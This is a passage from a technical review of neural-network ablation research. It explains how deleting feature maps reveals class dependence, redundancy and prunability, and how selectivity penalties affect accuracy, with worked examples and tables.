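Bau and colleagues' 77.7% is a balanced accuracy, the average of the reduced network's accuracy on ski resorts and its accuracy on other scenes, so it doesn't show that the 20 maps are enough to detect ski resorts reliably. The network could score 77.7% by recognizing every ski resort but mistaking about 45% of other scenes for one, by recognizing only 55% of ski resorts but making no such mistakes, or by something in between.

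Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) did a similar experiment in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* and reported both kinds of error. They used the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They measured a neuron's influence on a class by how much a small increase in its activity would change the network's output for that class, averaged over images of the class. They then kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the rest to zero.

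As few as 1% of the layer's neurons, or about 41, matched the full network on one class. Larger sets, still under a quarter of the layer, did better than it. The table below shows the share of each class's images that the network recognized with all its neurons, with the best set chosen by influence, and with the best set chosen by average activity.

| Class | All neurons | Best set by influence | Best set by activity |
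|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

In every case, all the images that the network assigned to the class belonged to it, so the improvement did not come from applying the label too freely. But Leino and colleagues chose the set sizes that gave the best results, so chance may have contributed to the gains if they used the same images to choose the sizes and to measure the final results.

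Bau and colleagues also found that removing the least important maps could raise accuracy on a class. This makes sense because some maps raise a rival class's score more than the correct class's.

Choosing neurons by activity worked much less well. Leino and colleagues needed at least half of the layer to match the full network this way, and with only about 1% of the layer's neurons, the network recognized no images of the class. A neuron that is highly active for pelicans may be just as active for most other birds, or may have little effect on the output.

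### Finding maps that back each other up

Ranking maps by the effect of deleting each one alone can miss the most damaging combination, because two maps that can substitute for each other both look unimportant. Suppose maps A and B both respond to snow, and either one is enough to recognize 80% of the images in a class. Map C responds to ski lifts and adds 10 percentage points, with or without the others, so the intact network recognizes 90%. Deleting A or B alone changes nothing, while deleting C alone lowers recognition to 80%, so C ranks first. Deleting C and one of the snow maps still leaves 80%, but deleting both snow maps leaves 10%.

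| Map | Accuracy lost when deleted alone (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The ranking by single deletions puts C first and A and B joint last. Deleting the top two maps removes C and one of the snow maps, leaving 80% accuracy. Deleting A and B instead would leave only 10%.

Zhou and colleagues' greedy search can detect some of these combinations. After deleting A, the search scores B as vital, whereas a ranking made in the intact network still lists B as harmless. But in this example the greedy search also starts with C, because deleting A or B first does no damage, so the importance of the snow maps appears only at the third step. Both methods can therefore underestimate how much damage deleting a set of a given size could do.

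The Shapley value in the last column comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For map k it is

φ(k) = average over all orders of [V(S with k) − V(S)]

Here the maps start out disabled and return one at a time in some order. S is the set of maps that return before k, and V is the accuracy with only those maps working. In the example, A adds 80 points in the half of all orders where it returns before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is 40 points. The values of all the maps add up to the accuracy of the full network minus the accuracy with none of them working.

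Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. There are far too many possible orders to try them all, so they sampled some at random and concentrated on the filters that might be among the top 100. They disabled a filter by fixing its output at its average value instead of zero.

Disabling the 10 filters with the highest values for overall accuracy reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters did not change accuracy. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because 20 filters chosen at random from the network's 17,216 include none of the top 20 about 98% of the time.

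These filters were critical to the whole network and were more common in early layers. To find filters that served a single class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy and recalculated the values using accuracy on that class. They reported that disabling the top 40 filters for carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells severely damaged recognition of that class without affecting overall accuracy. The exclusion must have helped protect overall accuracy, so this result is less surprising than Bau and colleagues' fall of only 0.7 points, which they found without such an exclusion. The class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers.

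Disabling the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values for carousels reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, and disabling the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When Ghorbani and Zou instead chose the filters by conductance, a gradient-based measure, accuracy was 64% and 40%. They used about 25 carousel images, so 20% and 64% correspond to 5 and 16 images. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentages are imprecise. Deleting filters by Shapley ranking also reduced accuracy on the four classes more than deleting them by a single-deletion ranking. Interactions between filters therefore matter in practice, and a class may depend on its key maps even more than single-deletion rankings suggest.

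### Choosing maps and testing them on the same images

Choosing the most damaging maps and measuring the damage on the same images exaggerates the effect, as it does when choosing the worst-hit class. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, for example, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used all the data from a brain-imaging experiment to choose the most responsive locations, then tested whether activity there could predict which of two tasks a person was doing. The predictions were over 90% accurate, but the procedure was just as accurate on random numbers.

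When they chose the locations using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the chance level of 50%. Accuracy at predicting the task from the real data also fell to chance. Predictions of what kind of object the person was looking at were still about 75% accurate, so that effect was real but smaller than it had seemed.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on validation images, which the network had not seen in training, but they describe no separate images for choosing the maps. Their greedy search was especially open to this error because it made a new choice at every step. Suppose that deleting any map changes the result for 2% of a class's images, as often for the better as for the worse, and that the class has 200 images. The most damaging of 256 maps would then appear to cost about 3 points by chance alone. Ten such steps could add up to almost 30 points of apparent damage,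 none of which would carry over to new images. (The true total would be lower, because each step leaves fewer correct answers to spoil.)

The comparison with random deletion doesn't correct for this, because the random sets weren't chosen for their effect. A fairer test would run the greedy search on half the images and measure the damage on the other half.

Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking the maps on separate training images. They had about 4,900 per class, so the ranking could also be much less noisy than one based on 100 or 200 images. If the maps affect training images somewhat differently from new ones, this method would underestimate the damage. Ghorbani and Zou also used separate images, choosing filters on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and testing on the other half.

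In these experiments too, deleting a few maps could destroy recognition of a class, so selection bias is unlikely to explain most of Zhou and colleagues' result. Some of their single deletions also damaged a class far more than chance could explain. But their averages of 28 and 40 points are probably too high, and they can't show whether greedy search finds more damaging sets than a simple ranking. Testing this would require using both methods on the same network and evaluating the chosen maps on new images.

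### Choosing units by what they respond to

Another way to avoid circularity is to choose units by their responses, without looking at accuracy. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photos without labels. They trained a simple classifier on the network's output to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and it reached an average top-5 accuracy of 61.5%. They used a separate set of pictures to identify units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words.

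Deleting the face units from all layers reduced top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten worst-hit categories. These included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Deleting the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues identified the worst-hit categories with one set of images and measured the drop with another, so chance results in the first set did not inflate the 53.2-point average.

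They also deleted random sets with the same number of units from each layer, and the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories. This result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who saw negligible damage after random deletions. The sets here were much larger (units selective for one of the four kinds of image made up 35.7% of fc6), and deleting that many random units could reduce accuracy on all categories by a similar amount. The control therefore shows that the damage from deleting face units was unusually concentrated, but not that the network could lose the same number of random units with little damage.

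The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy it tended to lose when Prince and colleagues deleted them, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and the change in accuracy. Leino and colleagues found that activity is a poor guide to which neurons matter, but they compared neurons for a fixed class, while Prince and colleagues compared categories for a fixed group of units. A neuron that is active for every image ranks high for every class when neurons are compared, but it has little effect on the order of categories because it adds about the same activity to each.

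*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a general-purpose audio model. Silencing 26 neurons that were specific to both classical music and jazz affected the classification of musical genres more than silencing randomly chosen neurons did.

All these experiments target one class or one kind of image at a time. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tests deleting the selective maps of every class together. The researchers deleted maps from one module (a group of consecutive layers) of a ResNet-50 at a time, either from most to least class-selective or in random order. In the intermediate modules, random deletion did more damage to overall accuracy. In the last module, deleting the most selective maps first did more damage throughout training. Deleting the maps for one class barely changes overall accuracy, but the losses add up when the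 deleted maps serve many classes.

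## Testing whether the remaining maps carry the same information

After Bau and colleagues deleted the 20 maps that mattered most for ski resorts, the other 492 might still have contained enough information to recognize one, but in a form the original output stage couldn't use. Deletion alone can't show whether they did, so researchers have also tried reconstructing missing units from the remaining ones, training new output stages, and deleting units in pairs.

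### Redundant units that cannot be deleted

Casper and colleagues constructed examples showing that neither redundancy nor prunability implies the other. Suppose two identical units, A and B, each have an activity of 1, and their outgoing weights to a class score are 6 and −4, respectively. Together they contribute 6 − 4 = 2. Deleting A leaves −4, and deleting B leaves 6.

The weights are ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where θ is the contribution the pair should make (here 2) and b can be any number (here 10). With b = 20 the weights would be 11 and −9, as in the first section's example. The pair would still contribute 2, but deleting either unit would do more damage.

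The table below compares this pair with two others. Both units have an activity of 1 for this image. In the last row, their activities vary independently from image to image.

| Units | Weights of A and B | Intact | A deleted | B deleted | Is B redundant? | Is B prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6, −4 | 2 | −4 | 6 | yes | no |
| Identical | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Unrelated | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | no | yes |

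In the last two rows B is idle, so deleting it changes nothing. Deletion gives the same results in both rows, although B is a copy of A in one and carries its own information in the other. Only comparing the units' activities can distinguish the two cases.

A redundant unit can always be removed without changing the network's output if the outgoing weights of the other units are adjusted to compensate. If unit C always equals A + 2B, and the weights of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 3, then the class score is A + B + 3(A + 2B) = 4A + 7B. A network without C computes the same score if the weights of A and B become 4 and 7. Deletion leaves them at 1 and 1, so it measures the effect of losing C without this adjustment.

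Weights as unequal as 6 and −4 are unlikely in a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 52 for weights of 6 and −4, 4 for weights of 2 and 0, and 2 for weights of 1 and 1, although all three pairs give the same total contribution when the units are identical. Weight decay therefore favours equal weights on identical units. Deleting one of two such units halves their combined contribution, which is often not enough to change the prediction.

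### Wider networks

Casper and colleagues then measured both properties in trained networks with between a quarter and four times the normal number of units per layer. On ImageNet they used ResNet18 and Inception-v3. Hardware limits kept them from training a whole Inception-v3 at more than its normal width, so they also trained versions in which they varied the width of only one layer, from a quarter to four times normal.

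To measure prunability, they estimated how many randomly chosen units the network could lose before 20% of its predicted labels changed. They did this for three random selections and kept the highest estimate. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which finds the smallest number of combined signals needed to account for a given share of the variation in a layer's activity. If 200 such signals account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 512 maps, the other 312 count as redundant.

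Redundancy was calculated for whole maps, but the random ablation treated each position in a map as a separate unit. The prunability results therefore don't show how many whole maps a network can do without.

In the ImageNet networks, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. Casper and colleagues calculated that both counts should double in untrained networks. At a rate of 3.15, going from a quarter of the normal width to four times that width would multiply the prunable units by about 98 but the total units by only 16. The prunable share would therefore rise about sixfold, while the redundant share would stay roughly constant.

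This is evidence against the explanation that wider networks are more tolerant because a larger share of their maps are copies. It fits the earlier calculation, in which a layer with more maps tolerates random deletion better even if none are copies. But the evidence is limited because Casper and colleagues measured ImageNet prunability in only one trial per network.

The extra units were not inevitable. For example, Casper and colleagues describe a task in which the correct label equals both the first binary digit of the input and the parity of the other N digits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). One unit is enough to read the first digit, but a network could instead work out the parity with 2^N units, one for each possible input, all of them equally necessary.

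More redundancy also doesn't mean that a network has learned real patterns. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width.

Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in width and in how much their initial random weights varied. When the initial weights varied little, wider networks were much more resistant to random ablation, but their units were only slightly more correlated. When the initial weights varied more, widening the networks made their units much more correlated but improved resistance to ablation much less. Accuracy did not fall with width in either group. A researcher relying on random ablation would therefore have judged the networks with more varied initial weights less redundant, although their units were more alike.

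In ResNet18, growth rates for separate blocks of layers ranged from 3.06 to 4.08 for prunable units and from 1.92 to 2.37 for redundant units, with no consistent trend from early to late blocks. Widening a single layer of Inception-v3 increased the number of these units only in that layer.

### Random subsets with the original output stage

Casper and colleagues' two measures covered different units, but in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same units. They used wide convolutional networks in which each unit of the last hidden layer is the average of one feature map, so setting a unit to zero has the same effect as deleting that map. They kept random subsets of these units, set the rest to zero without retraining, and averaged the results over 500 subsets of each size.

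A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 final maps kept its accuracy on the training images near 100% with about 100 of those maps, chosen at random. A network trained on CIFAR-100 with 1,024 final maps needed about 200 for the same result. Both networks could therefore lose about 80% of their final maps at random and stay near that accuracy.

Doimo and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the whole layer's activity from linear combinations of the maps in the same subsets. Subsets of at least this size reconstructed it almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. They call such a subset a clone, because it carries nearly the same information as the whole layer. These maps were both prunable and redundant.

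Deleting maps still increased errors on new images. A subset of a given size made about as many errors as a complete network trained at that width, and wider networks made fewer. Averaging over several clones reduces the noise in the prediction, much as averaging repeated measurements does, so clones can improve a network's accuracy even though it can function without them.

The clones did not develop in networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, however wide the last layer was, or in networks whose training stopped too early. In one CIFAR-10 network, the full layer classified every training image correctly by about epoch 160, but random subsets of 128 or 256 maps took about 20 epochs longer to do so.

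Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had only a modest effect on how fast the number of redundant units grew with width. The two findings are compatible because a layer can have many redundant units even if it can't be divided into near-complete copies.

On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues found no clones even in a ResNet50 with 8,192 final maps, four times the normal number. This network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and a random half of its final maps was not enough to reconstruct all the important variation in the rest. The scene classifiers that Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues studied had narrower last layers and a difficult task with 365 classes, so they probably did not contain clones either. Clones therefore probably don't explain why these classifiers tolerated random deletion.

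### Training a new output stage

Another approach is to train a new classifier on some of a layer's maps while the rest of the network stays unchanged. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik did this in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) for the 256 maps in conv5 of an AlexNet-style network trained on ImageNet. They used photographs of 20 kinds of object from the PASCAL VOC dataset and reduced each map to its highest value.

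For each class, they first trained a linear classifier on all 256 maps and ranked the maps by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The table shows how many maps the classifiers for some of the classes needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision with all 256. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images of the class above other images.

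| Class | Maps needed for 50% | Maps needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that most classes needed around 30 to 40 maps to reach 90% of full performance. This best fits their results for the network they had trained further on PASCAL images, in which 11 of the 20 classes fell in that range and only five needed more. In the original network, nine classes needed more than 40. They tested no sizes between 50 and 80, so a class listed at 80 might have needed only 51.

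For many classes, a small share of the maps contained most of the information that a linear classifier could use. This doesn't show that the other 216 or so maps were redundant with the chosen ones. Amjad and colleagues' result was informative because they tested both how many neurons were enough for classification (100) and how many had to be removed before it failed (about 250). To test for redundancy, Agrawal and colleagues would have needed to train a classifier on the lower-ranked maps as well.

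The classes also relied on different maps. For each pair of classes, Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 maps most useful to each class and found little overlap, although related classes shared more. Two random sets of 50 would share 19.5% of their maps on average.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) instead chose the units at random, as Shu later did. Using networks trained on ImageNet, they trained linear classifiers for other datasets on random subsets of the second-to-last layer. In ResNet50, each of the 2,048 neurons in that layer is the average of one feature map. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on a random 20% of these neurons, about 410, came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer.

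They called this *diffused redundancy* because many different random subsets worked about equally well. The next table shows the share of neurons they could discard at random while keeping at least 90% of the accuracy they got with the whole layer. The VGG-16 neurons are in a fully connected layer, so they don't correspond to individual feature maps.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 breeds) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 kinds) |
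|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

As in Shu's experiments, redundancy in this sense depended on the task. The same ResNet50 layer could lose 90% of its neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers. To judge whether a scene classifier's maps are redundant for its own 365 classes, a researcher would therefore have to train the new output stage on those classes.

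The redundancy also depended on the layer's width. It gradually disappeared when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower second-to-last layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed nearly all of them.

Diffused redundancy doesn't require near-identical neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on correlations between neurons and others with various amounts of dropout, and the share of neurons they could discard hardly changed. They also compared random subsets with principal components, which are combinations of neurons that capture as much of a layer's variation as possible. Subsets with more than about 20% of the neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as an equal number of principal components. A random subset can therefore capture most of the important variation even if its neurons all differ.

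As Nanda and colleagues removed more neurons, accuracy dropped mainly in a few classes, even with a retrained readout. Accuracy therefore still needs to be measured class by class after retraining.

### Information the network does not use

If a new classifier trained on the remaining maps succeeds, the information is available in those maps, but this doesn't show that the original network used it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) makes the same point about brain recordings. If a linear decoder can extract information from a group of neurons, a neuron that receives their signals could extract it too, but the decoder's success doesn't show that any neuron does.

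The identical units have weights of 6 and −4, so deleting the second raises their contribution to the class score from 2 to 6, which may make the prediction wrong. A new output stage would learn a weight of 2 for the remaining unit and restore the original contribution. Deletion therefore shows that the trained network depended on the second unit, even though the new output stage shows that the unit carried no unique information.

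A new classifier may also rely on a map that the original network does not use. Suppose a map is active for every bedroom and nothing else, but has an outgoing weight of zero. It contributes nothing to the network's predictions, yet a new classifier could use it to recognize bedrooms perfectly. If the network used a second map with the same activity, deleting that second map would destroy the network's recognition of bedrooms, even though the first map would still carry the same information.

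Failure to train a good linear classifier isn't conclusive either, because such a classifier can use only information that a weighted sum can extract. The later layers of a network like VGG-16 are nonlinear, so they might use combinations of conv5 maps that a linear classifier would miss.

Testing the same deletion with both the original output stage and a new one is more informative than either test alone. If accuracy falls with the original stage but recovers with the new one, the remaining maps have the information and the network was not using it effectively. If accuracy doesn't recover, the deleted maps probably carried something that the others lack, at least in a linear form. Bau and colleagues' 20 ski-resort maps have been tested only with the original output stage.

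### Deleting units in pairs

Pairwise deletion tests whether the trained network itself uses one unit as a backup for another. Let D be the damage from a deletion, such as the fall in accuracy. The interaction between units A and B is the damage from deleting both, minus the sum of the separate damages:

interaction(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

If the units affect different images, the damage from each deletion adds up and the interaction is zero. If either unit is sufficient alone, deleting one does no harm but deleting both does, so the interaction is positive. The interaction is negative under saturation, when the first deletion has already done most of the possible damage. Once accuracy has fallen to chance, a second deletion can't lower it much further.

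The table below shows these cases for a task with two equally common classes. The intact network is always right, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each unit is either on or off, and D is in percentage points.

| Units | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect different images | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Identical, and either is enough | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Identical, but the output stage needs both | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
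| Exclusive-or | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

In both rows with identical units, A and B are on for every image of the first class and off for every image of the second. In the first of these rows, the network chooses the first class if at least one unit is on. In the other, it does so only if both are on, so deleting one makes it choose the second class every time. The units carry the same information in both rows, but the interaction has the opposite sign because it also depends on how the later layers use the units.

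In the exclusive-or row, as in the earlier example, an image belongs to the first class if exactly one of two neurons is on. Each neuron alone provides no information about the class, but together they provide 1 bit. With identical units, each neuron alone provides 1 bit, and so does the pair. Researchers call the first arrangement *synergy* and the second *redundancy*.

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) compares networks trained on an exclusive-or task with networks trained to copy their inputs. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. The exclusive-or networks remained highly sensitive to losing synergistic neurons even with dropout, because removing one of these neurons can also make its partners less informative.

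In real networks, synergy may be more common in late layers. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) compared redundancy and synergy in groups of neurons and found that redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. This agrees with Safaai and colleagues, who found near-duplicate maps mainly in early layers, and is further evidence that late layers' tolerance of deletion does not come mainly from duplicate maps.

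Two maps can interact positively without being copies of each other. For the first ski resort in the toy network from the first section, the snow and slopes maps could each compensate for the other's deletion, although they responded to different things and neither could have reproduced the other's activity.

Meyes and colleagues deleted pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their small MNIST network. The layer has 20 units, so there are 190 possible pairs. They defined redundancy as a positive interaction. In one example, the network classified more than half of the images of a 6 correctly after either unit was deleted alone, but incorrectly after both were deleted. For those images, each unit could clearly compensate for the loss of the other. The two units may have had similar activity, or they may have contributed different evidence, as snow and slopes did.

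Deletions can also interact when they improve accuracy. Deleting unit 5 alone raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points, and deleting unit 10 alone raised it by 0.45. Deleting both raised it by 5.16 points, more than the sum of 3.59. Because an improvement counts as negative damage, the interaction is −5.16 + 3.59 = −1.57. Saturation does not explain this negative value, so interpreting an interaction requires looking at the separate effects too.

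### Conflicting definitions of redundancy

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used the opposite definition. The study examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into more interpretable features, and deleted features singly, in pairs and in threes. The outcome was the change in features of a later layer, expressed as an effect size d (the average change divided by a measure of spread). For three features, the redundancy ratio was

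R = |d(A, B and C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

A ratio of 1 means that the combined effect equals the sum of the single effects, and Kendiukhov interpreted a lower ratio as redundancy. The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. Of 5,000 measured effects from the triple deletions, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the single effects and 0.14% were larger. By Meyes and colleagues' definition, the same data show almost no redundancy.

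The conflict arises because redundancy has opposite effects on adding and deleting units. Let V be the accuracy with only the named units working. The interaction between two deletions is then

V(A) + V(B) − V(A and B) − V(neither)

Now suppose that a researcher starts with neither unit and restores them. The gain from restoring both, minus the sum of the separate gains, is

V(A and B) + V(neither) − V(A) − V(B)

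The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects has the same size but the opposite sign when units are deleted instead of restored. If two units are identical and either one is enough, restoring both gains less than the sum of the separate gains, while deleting both does more damage than the sum of the separate damages. A joint effect smaller than the sum is therefore a sign of backup when units are restored, but not when they are deleted.

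Kendiukhov's low ratios could have explanations other than redundancy. Each group of three contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early feature may have acted partly through a later one. If three features form a chain in which each works only through the next, deleting any one of them has the same effect as deleting all three, so the ratio is 1/3 even though no feature is a backup for another.

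The measure of spread could also lower the ratio. It may be the spread of the changes themselves, and deleting different features may cause equally large changes that vary independently. If so, the average change grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. Even if the raw effects added up perfectly, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, for pairs and 1/√3, or 0.58, for groups of three, close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59.

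Shared information should produce lower ratios for features linked to the same biological process than for features linked to different ones. The seven groups linked to a single process averaged a ratio of 0.59, and the one group that combined two processes had a ratio of 0.56. One combined group is too few for a firm comparison, but the result provides no evidence that shared information caused the low ratios.

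Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, defines redundancy differently. For each layer, the method builds two graphs that link units with similar activity, one using their values before the activation function (such as a ReLU) and one using their values after it. A unit counts as redundant if it contributes little to the main differences between the two graphs.

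Wang tested this score by deleting small groups of units from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, without retraining. Deleting groups with high scores lowered accuracy by an average of 0.719 percentage points more than deleting groups with low scores. The score therefore helps predict which units are safe to delete, which is evidence about prunability in Casper and colleagues' sense. The result doesn't show that other units carry the same information. Two identical units would get about the same score, so both could score high even though either could replace the other.

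Wang also used the score to shrink larger networks, but retrained them before measuring the final accuracy. An AlexNet for CIFAR-10 lost 58.6% of its parameters, and its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.7%. The original network had trained for only five epochs and the smaller one trained for five more, so the extra training may explain the improvement.

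## Training networks to have more or less selective maps

Every deletion experiment starts with a trained network, whose later layers have learned weights that suit the maps they receive. If deleting a map harms performance, that shows the network relies on the map, but not that it had to learn such a map.

Two toy networks illustrate the difference. Both sort images into four equally common classes, using four maps that are either on (1) or off (0). In network A, each class has its own map, which is on for that class only, and the class's score is the value of that map. In network B, each class has its own map, which is off for that class and on for the other three, and the class's score is minus the value of that map. When classes tie for the highest score, the network picks one of them at random.

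| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index of each map | 1 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy with all four maps | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on class 1 without map 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy on each other class without map 1 | 100% | 50% |

Deleting maps from network A would show that each class in that network depends on one highly selective map, but network B does the same task equally well without any such maps. To find out whether networks need selective maps, researchers have to train networks that have fewer of them.

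### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos did this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training loss. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class, the loss is

loss = −ln(p) − α·(mean selectivity index)

They calculated the index of every map on each batch of training images, averaged it within each layer, and then averaged over the layers so that the late layers wouldn't dominate just because they have more maps. They left out the output scores, which have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

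Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and a mean index of 0.22 adds 0.22. For each value of α, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds.

Their main network was a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Without the extra term, the network's accuracy was 51.57% and its mean index was 0.35. With α = −1, accuracy rose to 53.60% and the index fell to 0.22. The gain is much larger than the uncertainty in either average accuracy, which was under 0.2 points. The table below shows how accuracy changed as the penalty lowered the index in three kinds of network.

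| Network and dataset | Index without penalty | Index with penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

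A map with an index of 0.35 is about twice as active for its preferred class as for the others, while a map with an index of 0.01 is only 2% more active. ResNet20 could therefore classify CIFAR-10 nearly as well as usual when its average map was barely more active for one class than for the others. In a ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 1 percentage point.

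Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the weakest reward (α = 0.1) lowered it detectably, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested several other explanations for this harm. In ResNet20, the reward left many maps permanently inactive, but replacing the ReLU with a version that prevents this hardly helped. Most maps still responded to at least 80% of images after accuracy had begun to fall, so they had not become silent for most inputs. Nearly all maps changed their preferred class at least once during training, so the reward had not locked them into the class they initially preferred.

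### Is selectivity harmful or just unnecessary?

A network can lower the index, and so reduce the penalty, without losing any information about the classes. Suppose a map has an activity of 1 for one class and 0 for all others, which gives an index of 1. If the network adds 10 to the map's activity for every image, the values become 11 and 10, and the index falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. The next layer can cancel the extra 10 by changing its bias.

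Leavitt and Morcos therefore needed measures that such a shift would not change. One was precision, the share of a map's most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. The penalty also lowered precision and mutual information, so its effect was not just a shift of this kind.

They also trained networks with a penalty on a different measure, d′, which divides the same difference in mean activity by the spread of activity within the two groups:

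d′ = (μ_max − μ_rest) / √(½·(σ²_max + σ²_rest))

Adding a constant leaves d′ unchanged. Lowering d′ did much less harm than raising it, as before, but this time ResNet18's accuracy did not improve. So there is stronger evidence that networks can do without much of their class selectivity than that selectivity harms them.

Whether selectivity is harmful also depends on what a network has to do. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a follow-up study by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selective networks handled natural changes to images better. However, more selective ones could be better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to cause errors.

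Class selectivity is also just one kind of specialization. A map that responds only to vertical edges has a low class selectivity index, so penalizing the index does not stop a network from learning such maps. Leavitt and Morcos mention an earlier study in which deleting units that strongly preferred edges of one orientation did more damage than deleting other units.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) tests a similar idea outside convolutional classifiers. It proposes a way to inhibit monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, during training. The method gave equal or better results in a language model (BERT), an image transformer and a recurrent network. Deactivating these neurons worked less well, possibly because deactivation can make a network more monosemantic.

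### Selectivity in combinations of maps

Network B has a perfectly selective combination of maps, even though no single map is highly selective. Dividing the sum of all four maps by 3 and then subtracting map 1 gives 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class. Penalizing selectivity in single maps might similarly move it into combinations instead of removing it.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of maps in two networks that correlate most strongly. If one network's maps are just recombinations of the other's, the distance between the networks is zero. Even networks trained in the same way differ, so they used the distance between networks with the same penalty as a baseline. Penalized and unpenalized networks were farther apart than this baseline at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but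 the weakest in ResNet18.

This suggests that the penalty did more than recombine the maps. But the baseline came only from penalized networks, so the distance could also be larger because unpenalized networks differ more from one another.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers searched each layer for the combinations of maps with the highest selectivity index, using one set of images for the search and another for the measurement. Averaged over the network, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not just moved selectivity from single maps to combinations of maps.

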